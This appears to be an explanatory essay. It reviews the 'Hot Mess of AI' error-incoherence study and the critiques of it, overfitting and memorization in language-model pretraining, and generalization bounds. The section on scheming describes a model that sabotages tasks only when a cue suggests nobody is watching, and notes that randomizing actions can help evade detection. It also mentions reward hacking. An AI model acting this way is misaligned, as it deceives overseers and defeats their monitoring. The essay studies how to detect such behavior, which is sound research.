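The last task is a simplified version of an inner optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Hägele and colleagues wrote a program that minimizes a bowl-shaped function of four variables step by step. They trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step, then ran each transformer for 2,048 steps on its own predictions.

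The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the average length of a model's reasoning on a question, for every frontier model tested. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. Because harder questions tend to take longer, the study also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer answers were much more incoherent, though about as accurate.

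Giving a model a larger reasoning budget in advance had a slight effect in the opposite direction, except for Sonnet 4. Averaging answers had a large effect in that direction. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging *E* answers divided the variance by about *E* and didn't change the bias, as theory predicts for ensembles. Averaging four answers from the first model in the example above would lower its variance to 0.05 and its error-incoherence to 0.2, while its squared bias would stay at 0.20. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

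Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but about as incoherent or somewhat more so on the hardest group, where the trend was noisy. Incoherence also rose with size in Gemma 3 on the hardest questions, while Llama 3 showed no such rise on MMLU. Among the imitation optimizers, bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues infer that these networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

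### The dispute over size and goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the result on length but calls the emphasis on size selective, because larger models were equally coherent or more so in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three kinds of evidence, the survey and the imitation optimizers, show a clear rise in incoherence. That count is correct, but the survey records opinions and the optimizers are tiny. The evidence from language models matters most for this question, and it is mixed.

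RobertM also objects to what counts as bias, arguing that a small network that fails to follow the downhill path is incapable, which has little in common with competently pursuing an unwanted goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that trends in loss often extrapolate from toy systems to large ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence. But even if the trend in bias extrapolates perfectly, it is a trend in errors caused by inability, while the worry about advanced systems is that some errors will remain when ability is no longer the problem.

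In the comments on RobertM's post, David Johnston offered a better link between the measure and misaligned goals. He argued that if systems become generally competent before training has settled their goals, they should fail by competently and consistently doing the wrong thing. Inconsistent failures would be evidence against this picture, which Johnston thought was clear in direction but very weak.

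In another exchange, about a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, RobertM asked why its error-incoherence of almost 1 should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein said this would be a much better position to be in, since any unintended goal would not persist across copies of the model or over time. But the reassurance comes from the tiny bias rather than the ratio, which would be the same if both kinds of error were a hundred times larger.

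The paper's theoretical argument is that optimizers of a fixed loss are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems, so nobody should expect a language model to become one without considerable effort. RobertM countered that systems that produce grammatical English are also rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that developers have to work for every such property. AI companies work hard to build systems that solve long problems reliably. In his view, this lowers the total error without favoring either bias or variance, so the open question is what the remaining failures look like.

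### The ratio and accuracy

Hägele and colleagues chose a ratio to separate the type of error from its frequency, but it can't do this when the outcome is simply pass or fail. If a model's code passes a unit test in a share *p* of runs, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is then *p*, the success rate. A model that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9 and one that passes once in ten has 0.1, although both have a variance of 0.09.

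*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme version of this problem in the logarithmic measure. When each answer is a single letter, the geometric mean puts nearly all its probability on the model's most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias almost vanishes and every mistake counts as variance, however rare mistakes are. When the researchers ran the original code on invented data, eight correct answers out of nine gave an error-incoherence of 1.000, while one correct answer and eight identical wrong ones gave 0.125.

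Over a set of questions, the ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. Questions to which a weak model always gives the same wrong answer keep its ratio low. A stronger model that solves those questions can have a higher ratio even if it changes its answers less often.

Graham and colleagues then measured variation in the same data in four other ways: the entropy of the answers (zero if all agree), how often two answers to a question disagree, how often an answer differs from the most common one, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On GPQA and on the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models therefore varied less, and where their error-incoherence rose, it was because their consistent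 error had fallen even faster than their variation.

The result on length is less exposed to this objection, because the longer and shorter answers to the same question were about equally accurate.

### Other explanations for scattered answers

That comparison has a different weakness, which is that the questions themselves might explain the pattern. A question may have only one answer that a short argument can support, but several that a long argument can make plausible. Long answers would then vary more whichever model wrote them. The paper establishes the correlation but does not investigate its mechanism, so it doesn't rule this out.

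The measure may also group together failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look up a fact it could have found with one tool call, or have all the relevant information and weigh it badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should correct the first failure, and prompting the agent to gather information should correct the second. A failure that persists after both changes would point to the agent's values, and if it recurs in every run, the measure already counts it as bias. Nobody appears to have run this test on the paper's data, though Hägele and colleagues say that complex incoherent behavior in more natural settings still needs to be characterized.

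Graham and colleagues add two reasons why even a perfectly coherent agent might give varying answers. The prompt may be ambiguous, so that different samples resolve it differently, or the agent may be indifferent between the options. Either might explain why, in *The Hot Mess of AI*, Sonnet 4 switches between two answers on almost every sample when asked about being disconnected. To exclude both, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that were high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They sampled 20 open-ended answers to each and had another model group the answers that one agent could sincerely hold together. Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged about 1.06 such groups per question.

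Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow bad behavior did much worse. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI and usually count their bad answers, but the count doesn't show whether a stable goal produced them.

### What the authors revised

Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post that accompanied *The Hot Mess of AI*, which he said was much hastier than the paper. A co-author had already conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name. The paper measured whether errors agree across samples, not how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within one transcript are related. It now uses "error-incoherence", although the abstract on the ICLR website still uses "incoherence".

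In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures. They add that their method needs well-defined targets, so it reveals little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They conclude that reward hacking, where a model scores well by means its designers did not intend, deserves relatively more attention, because flaws in the training objective produce bias. The paper's abstract still includes their prediction that AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

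### A model that defects only on a cue

RobertM complained that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", since it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody else wants. Whether he is right depends on what the tester averages over.

Suppose a model always sabotages its task when the prompt contains a cue, such as a sign that nobody is watching, and otherwise does the work properly. The cue appears in one prompt in ten. Sabotage scores 1, proper work scores 0, and the target is 0.

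| Treatment of the cue | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always present | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always absent | 0 | 0 | undefined, as there is no error |
| Averaged over | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model is the same in each row and is deterministic. When the tester averages over prompts with and without the cue, the mean score is 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. If the cue appeared in one prompt in a thousand, the error-incoherence would be 0.999, so more selective sabotage looks more accidental by this measure.

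A standard identity separates the two sources of variance. With *Y* for the score and *C* for the cue,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid C)\big]}_{\text{scatter with the cue held fixed}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid C]\big)}_{\text{effect of the cue}}$$

In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.09. In the GPQA and MMLU experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a cue in the worked examples would count as variance because those examples change between samples. On SWE-bench and the safety questions, the prompt stays the same, so a cue in it would count as bias. The imitation optimizers choose every token deterministically, so all their variance comes from the different starting points.

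Graham and colleagues divided entropy in a similar way. They asked 20 questions neutrally and with two added framings, such as that the conversation was a safety evaluation or that it was off the record. In models whose answers varied appreciably, the answers varied several times more within a framing than between framings. Each frontier model held a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. This method can detect the effect of a cue only if the tester thinks to vary that cue.

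### Evidence about scheming

A competent schemer would wait for a cue that tests do not contain, and until then its errors would be ordinary mistakes. A model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04 has an error-incoherence of 0.8, whether it is honest or is a schemer that has not yet seen its cue. High error-incoherence on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is not scheming.

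Variation across identical runs gives some reason to doubt that a fixed goal caused the particular errors in the test. If a coding agent deletes a file in 3 of 30 identical runs, a settled plan to delete that file is an unlikely explanation. It is still possible, because randomizing can be a good strategy, for example to avoid detection. Testers should score outcomes as well as actions, because an agent can reach the same harmful result by a different route each time.

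Low error-incoherence doesn't establish scheming either. A model that names the same wrong capital for a country every time may have learned a false fact. A more informative test would compare the model's behavior when it has reason to believe it is monitored and when it has reason to believe it isn't, holding each condition fixed and reporting the bias as an absolute number. A rise in harmful bias when monitoring seems to stop is a warning sign, regardless of how error-incoherence changes.

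## Overfitting when data are fresh, repeated or memorized

A model can overfit when its training sample is small enough for it to fit the sample's random quirks. Frontier developers pretrain on far larger samples, although good new text is becoming scarce. In the later stages of training, they use much less data and repeat it more often.

### Tokens per parameter

Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use far more, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites ratios of up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter.

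The training program computes the loss on each batch before it updates the parameters on that batch. On a first pass through the data, the recorded training loss is therefore a loss on new text. If the text is well shuffled and has no duplicates, this loss differs from the test loss only by sampling noise. A real gap can appear only when the finished model is re-evaluated on the batches it was trained on.

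Even then, the model's storage capacity limits how far memorization can lower the training loss. Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found that the models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model could store 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. If a typical token carries about 3 bits (a loss of about 2.1), memorization could lower the average training loss by less than 0.1%. At the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the limit is 0.18 bits per token, or about 6% of the loss. Storing the whole text would take roughly one parameter per token, about 20 times as many as is compute-optimal.

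Similar experiments in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of transformers, so the figure of 3.6 bits is not universal. A lower capacity would make the limit on memorization even tighter.

Morris and colleagues also found that double descent occurs where the size of the dataset, in bits, begins to exceed the model's capacity. Frontier pretraining has far more data than that. Its loss follows a different pattern, which researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law:

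$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to many training runs. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the next word is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by a model that is too small, and the third is the loss added by too little data. No term rises with model size, so the law includes neither classical overfitting nor double descent. The law is an empirical regularity, and it assumes that every token is new.

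We can infer fairly safely from open models that the leading closed models are also in this regime, because the margin is so large.

### Repeating a small dataset

Kim and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which computing power is unlimited and text is not. They trained models for many epochs on 200 million tokens of web text, with standard settings. For a model with 300 million parameters, repetition lowered the test loss at first and then raised it. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a tenfold increase in parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. So the textbook U-shaped curve does occur in language models if the data are scarce enough.

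The remedy also came from the textbooks. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, much like the penalty in ridge regression, and developers commonly set it to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that 0.8 worked best for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for their two largest. With these settings, loss fell steadily with size, following

$$L=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43$$

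where *N* is in billions. This gives about 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion, and no model size gets below 3.43. The theorem on ridge regression, by which a well-chosen penalty removes the double-descent peak, predicts the same steady improvement, though it does not cover transformers.

Averaging the outputs of separately trained models lowered the loss further. The loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models approaches 3.34 as models are added, and three models are enough to get below 3.43. Choosing the settings for an ensemble lowered the limit to 3.27. The best ensemble members were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model, so each one overfitted more. One explanation is that part of this overfitting is variance between training runs, which averaging reduces. Kim and colleagues favor a related account, in which each member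 happens to learn different useful features. All three limits are extrapolations from a few model sizes and ensembles of at most five members.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted a formula for the damage that repetition does. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, and compared each loss with what the Chinchilla law would predict if repeated tokens were as good as new ones. The simplest version of their law adds one term for the difference:

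$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^{\beta}}+P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Here *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* the number of epochs after the first, and *P* a fitted constant. Repetition lowers the third term, because the model still learns from further passes, but raises the last term. In a more flexible version of the formula, which fits better, each additional epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty coefficient by about 70%.

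A larger model can be the better choice even though the penalty grows with model size. For 500 million tokens and a fixed computing budget, the optimum was 700 million parameters and ten epochs under the Chinchilla law, but 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs under the most detailed version of the new law. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models. The larger one reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller one. One reason is that, under the simple formula, the larger model's penalty is 2 × 4.4 = 8.8 times *P*, while the smaller model's is 9 × 1.4 = 12.6 times *P*.

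The same formula suggests that frontier pretraining should cause little overfitting. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for eight epochs on 200 million unique tokens has a penalty of 49 times *P*. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 3.75 trillion unique tokens, or 15 trillion in total, would have a penalty of 0.006 times *P*. The second model is far outside the range of the fitted data, so the exact ratio means little, but its penalty is smaller by a factor of thousands.

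### How many epochs are useful

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which training for up to about four epochs on the same data was nearly as good as training on fresh data. That number depends on the model and how developers train it. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models on a pool of 1 billion tokens and varied the batch size, the number of text sequences processed before each update. Test loss was lowest at about 64 sequences, while public recipes for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048.

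For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 lowered the best test loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the number of useful epochs from 8 to 20. For a model with 153 million parameters, the number of useful epochs rose from 40 to 112. In the later epochs, the larger batch gave lower training loss but higher test loss, a clear sign of overfitting. Min thinks the noise in small-batch updates probably acts as regularization. Batches of 16 were too small, and again gave lower training loss and higher test loss.

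Min then packed the same documents into new sequences in each epoch. This and two changes to the embeddings (the parameters that represent individual tokens) raised the number of useful epochs to 32 for the largest model and 240 for the smallest. When overfitting begins therefore depends on more than the amount of text.

These experiments repeat all the data equally often. In a real corpus, most documents occur once and some occur many times. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, imitated this by drawing 90% of the training tokens from fresh documents and 10% from a smaller pool that they repeated. They kept the total computation fixed and varied the pool's size.

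A moderate number of repeats did the most damage. For a model with 344 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. The model reached only the loss that a run without repetition would reach with two thirds of the computation. A large pool repeated a few times is almost like fresh text, and a tiny pool takes up little of the model's capacity, however often it recurs. The model can also memorize a pool of intermediate size, but doing so uses up capacity it needs for other text.

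Across the experiments, the highest test loss was only 1.0 to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. But loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even a small increase can cancel out the gain from using much more compute. Larger models reached their worst point after fewer repeats. For models with about 60 billion parameters, the fitted formula puts that point at an impossible value of less than one repeat, so it can't predict the damage in frontier models. It still suggests that heavy duplication in part of a corpus could matter for a model that has plenty of data overall.

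### Memorized passages

A model can store many passages word for word and still predict new text well. Memorization is therefore not the same as overfitting, which by definition makes predictions on new data worse.

Reproducing a passage does not prove that a model has stored it either. A model that can do arithmetic may correctly complete "2 to the power of 100 equals" without ever having met that sum. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, usually a larger one that has learned from much more data. For a text *x*, the memorized information is approximately

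$$\text{mem}(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If encoding a passage takes 300 bits with the reference model and 50 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 250 bits of it. If both models predict the passage equally well, the measured memorization is zero.

In one experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers found 1,000 sequences that a language model could complete verbatim. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained another model, which could still complete a considerable fraction of them. Many of the texts the first model had memorized were software licenses, which circulate in many slightly different versions.

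Repetition is nonetheless the best-supported cause of verbatim recall. The literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025) finds that repeated text is reliably easier to extract, and larger models memorize more and need fewer repetitions. A common test gives the model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 32 exactly. By this test, a 1-billion-parameter model in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) did much of its memorizing early in training.

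Recall also depends on where in the text the prompt comes from. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), models recalled repeated book excerpts much better when the prompt came from the beginning of the excerpt than from a random place in it. A test that only uses prompts from random places could therefore miss much of what a model has stored.

Developers can largely prevent verbatim recall. *Apertus* (2025) trained an open model with a modified loss that leaves out some tokens, so the model never learns to predict every word of a passage. The paper found no verbatim memorization of test passages, even after 128 exposures.

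Memorization barely affects the generalization gap, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model has stored a million passages of 100 tokens each, and each passage occurs 100 times in its training data. At 3 bits per token, the stored passages take up about 1% of the model's capacity. All the copies together make up less than 0.1% of the 15 trillion training tokens, so even perfect recall of them would lower the average training loss by less than 0.1%. That much memorization is enough to cause serious copyright or privacy problems, but it would be hard to detect from the loss.

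Memorization and generalization may use a network's capacity in different ways. In Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), toy models stored individual data points when trained on little data and general features when trained on more. Double descent occurred in the transition. A large language model probably memorizes some parts of its data while generalizing from others.

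### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Overfitting is a more practical concern after pretraining, because good examples are few and extra epochs of fine-tuning may soon stop helping, as with Nemotron-Cascade 2. But repetition can help on specialized data. When Kim and colleagues continued pretraining a model on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than a single model trained the usual way on the full 73 billion.

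In reinforcement learning, a model can overfit to problems it sees repeatedly, even though it writes a new answer at each attempt. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs that a proof checker could verify, with the checker's verdict as the reward. Over about 13 epochs, reward on held-out problems rose to a peak of 0.581 and later diverged from reward on the training problems, which continued to improve. The checker's verdicts were still correct, so the paper attributes the divergence to overfitting to the training problems.

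In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), researchers trained a model on a single mathematics problem, sampling 1,024 answers to it at every step. Accuracy on that problem leveled off within 100 steps, but accuracy on test problems continued to rise. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, the model's answers to the training problem finally degenerated into long, unintelligible text in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. Its answers to test problems remained normal and accurate.

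The researchers call this overfitting, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because performance on new problems did not get worse. A single problem can hardly teach a model mathematics in general. Training on it probably made the model use skills from pretraining more reliably, and those skills don't depend on the details of that one problem.

When the same researchers used a larger set of problems, test performance still began to fall before training accuracy had leveled off. The number of examples is therefore a poor predictor of overfitting in reinforcement learning, and developers need to track performance on held-out problems during training. This does not detect flaws in the reward itself, since a model can exploit the same flaw on new problems.

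### Will scarce data stop progress?

One reassuring argument is that AI progress must soon stall for lack of data. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. According to the argument, if developers can only respond by making models larger and repeating data more, the models will overfit and stop improving.

OpenAI's pretraining results are evidence against severe overfitting in its newer models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of held-out text from its code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the newer models were overfitting badly, this loss should have risen.

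In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of the evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under the Chinchilla law, steady growth in model size and data gives smaller and smaller improvements, so something else must have changed, such as training efficiency or how fast OpenAI scaled up.

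Other readers disagree about how much the record proves. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes it as confirmation of that claim, but would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He adds that the held-out set is small and that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have affected the comparison, but he doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact.

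gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the acceleration in *gw's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the flat stretch wasn't evidence of a data limit, and the steep fall may not last.

A more basic limitation is that the record contains only test losses. Without the training losses and the number of epochs, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the models overfit. Another limitation is that the held-out text is code, and developers may find new training data more easily for code than for ordinary prose. But the record does show that held-out loss was still falling in 2026, so overfitting had not stopped pretraining progress at OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a falling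 curve for Anthropic's models too.

The argument also assumes that a given amount of text has a fixed value. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Kim and colleagues estimate that their best method needs about a fifth as much data as standard training to reach the same loss. Min's results suggest that developers may run out of training time before repeating data stops helping. By her extrapolation, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years of small-batch training to get close to its best loss.

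Capabilities can also improve without any change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The claim that models must stall because they overfit has little support. In the repeated-data experiments, overfitting depended heavily on settings that developers can change, and OpenAI's models continued to improve on held-out text. Scarce data may still slow progress. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that nobody knows how low the loss can go, so we cannot tell from past results how much improvement remains.

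### What a small generalization gap leaves open

In frontier pretraining, the generalization gap is small mainly because there is so much data. With 1,875 tokens per parameter, a model cannot memorize enough to lower its training loss much, whatever else it has learned. This undermines another reassuring argument, that a model with a small gap must have learned what its developers intended and not just tricks that work on the training data.

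A small gap therefore doesn't show which of two rules a model has learned if both work equally well on text from the training source. If many web pages repeat the same false belief, a model that learns to state it will do well on held-out pages from the same collection. This would not count as overfitting, because the error is a real pattern in the source. More data from that source would make the model reproduce the error more reliably.

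The gap is also an average over all tokens. If a model behaves badly at one position in a million, and its loss there is higher by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, which no developer would notice. Bad behavior that occurs only in situations absent from both the training and test data doesn't affect the gap.

The same evidence weakens the argument that a large model will pick up a bad goal from accidents of its pretraining sample, as the degree-nine polynomial picked up noise from its ten points. Such accidents have little scope to shape the model as a whole when it trains on trillions of mostly fresh tokens. Unintended goals are more likely to come from patterns that recur throughout the data, or from what the reward in later training actually favors, and a low test loss does not rule out either source.

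## What capacity bounds and compression bounds guarantee

A generalization bound puts an upper limit on a model's loss on new data without using a held-out test. The limit is the training loss plus a penalty for complexity. How useful the bound is depends mostly on how it measures complexity.

### Counting the rules a model could have learned

Suppose someone fixes a single classification rule before seeing any data and then tests it on *n* i.i.d. examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's true error exceeds its observed error by at most √(log(1/δ)/(2*n*)). For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.2 percentage points.

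Training picks its rule after looking at the data, and among many rules some will fit by luck. If there are *M* candidates, we can allow each a failure probability of δ/*M*, which changes the penalty to √((log *M* + log(1/δ))/(2*n*)). The guarantee then holds for all candidates at once, including the one training picks, which is called uniform convergence. Because of the logarithm, a million candidates raise the penalty only to 2.9 points. But a network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, and its penalty is 3,300 points.

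Many of those settings label the data identically, so it makes more sense to count labelings. A class of rules "shatters" a set of points if its rules can produce every possible yes-or-no labeling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that uniform convergence holds for every data distribution exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The penalty scales roughly as the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to *n*.

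The number of parameters can be a poor guide to VC dimension. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the sine curves sin(α*x*), which have a single parameter but an infinite VC dimension. If the points are suitably placed, a fast enough wave can pass above or below each one in any pattern, however many points there are.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class fits coin flips on the actual training inputs. Give each input a random label σ of +1 or −1, find the rule that agrees best with these labels, and average over many rounds of flips:

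$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big]$$

A single rule has a Rademacher complexity of 0, because its hits and misses on random labels cancel on average. A class with two rules, "always +1" and "always −1", scores about 0.08 on 100 inputs, because one of them matches whichever label came up more often. A class that can fit every labeling scores 1. For yes-or-no classification, a standard bound on the error adds the Rademacher complexity to the training error, so when the complexity is 1, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%.

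Large networks do badly on both measures. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) cites a VC-type penalty that scales as depth times width divided by √*n*. Ignoring constants, the penalty is about 21, or 2,100%, for a network with five layers of 1,024 units each and MNIST's 60,000 training images of digits. Bringing it below 100% would take more than 26 million images.

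### The random-label experiment

The calculation might overstate what networks can fit in practice. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by training standard image classifiers on the 50,000 training photos of CIFAR-10, which belong to ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy, with the same settings and only moderately longer training. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves. With the true labels and no regularization, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

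Only the labels differed between the two runs, so a bound that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples must give the same penalty for both. The gap was 90 points with random labels and 14 with true labels, so the bound has to allow at least 90 points in both cases. This rules out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations of the smaller gap. It also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much a training procedure's output can change, whatever the labels are, when one example changes.

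The classical account still failed when networks were regularized. Weight decay and randomly cropped images raised test accuracy on the true labels to about 89%, but a similar network could fit random labels even with weight decay, although AlexNet, an older architecture, could not. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels from a thousand categories without retuning. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2*n* + *d* parameters to fit any labels on *n* inputs of *d* numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of what their network had.

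These classifiers had 33 parameters per example and trained for many epochs, whereas compute-optimal pretraining uses 20 tokens per parameter. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry 15.6 bits each, so a language model would have to store 312 bits per parameter to fit them. That is almost 90 times the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. The experiment shows that capacity bounds fail for image classifiers, but its finding that networks can fit random labels does not carry over to language model pretraining.

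### Counting only the rules that training finds

One response was to shrink the class of networks that the bound covers. On real data, gradient descent may reach only a small set of well-behaved networks, and a bound for that set might be tight. Many researchers therefore replaced parameter counts with norms of the trained weights, such as their distance from the starting values.

Nagarajan and Kolter found that these norms grow with the amount of data. They trained the five-layer digit classifier on training sets of different sizes, updating it after every image. Test error fell as *n* to the power −0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as *n* to the power 0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by almost two thirds but loosened the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds scaled better with larger batches.

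They then proved that in some cases no smaller class can help. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative coordinates and *D* coordinates of noise. Training adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label, so the weights contain the right direction plus the noise from every training example. With 100 training examples and *D* = 100,000, the informative coordinates of a new input add 4 to the score for the correct label, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier is wrong about four times in 100,000.

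Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, without changing the labels, gives a dataset that was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. Each example's own noise had added about 32 to its score. In the reversed dataset it subtracts about 32, which brings the total to about −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Every trained classifier has a bad dataset of this kind. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share δ of all datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has a different bad dataset. The bound therefore comes out close to 100%, even if the class contains only classifiers that training would produce, all with tiny test errors.

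The proof covers two-sided bounds, which limit how far training and true error can differ in either direction. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, also fail in their examples. They leave open whether uniform convergence works with explicit regularization such as weight decay. They also note that setting the noise weights to zero would produce a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound, but that bound would apply to a different classifier.

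### The countable-hypothesis bound

The argument with *M* candidates gave each of them an equal share of the allowed failure probability, but unequal shares work just as well. Give each possible model *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with weights that sum to at most 1, and let the guarantee for *h* fail with probability δ*P*(*h*). For one fixed model, a gap larger than ε has a probability of at most exp(−2*n*ε²/Δ²). Setting this equal to δ*P*(*h*) and solving for ε gives the countable-hypothesis bound:

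$$R(h)-\hat R(h)\le\Delta\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+\log\frac1{P(h)}\Big)}$$

- *R*(*h*) is the model's expected loss on new data, and the same symbol with a hat is its average training loss.
- Δ is the range of values the loss can take, which is 1 for an error rate.
- *P*(*h*) is the weight of the model, or its prior. Someone must fix it before seeing the training data, but it need not be true in any sense, and training need not use it.
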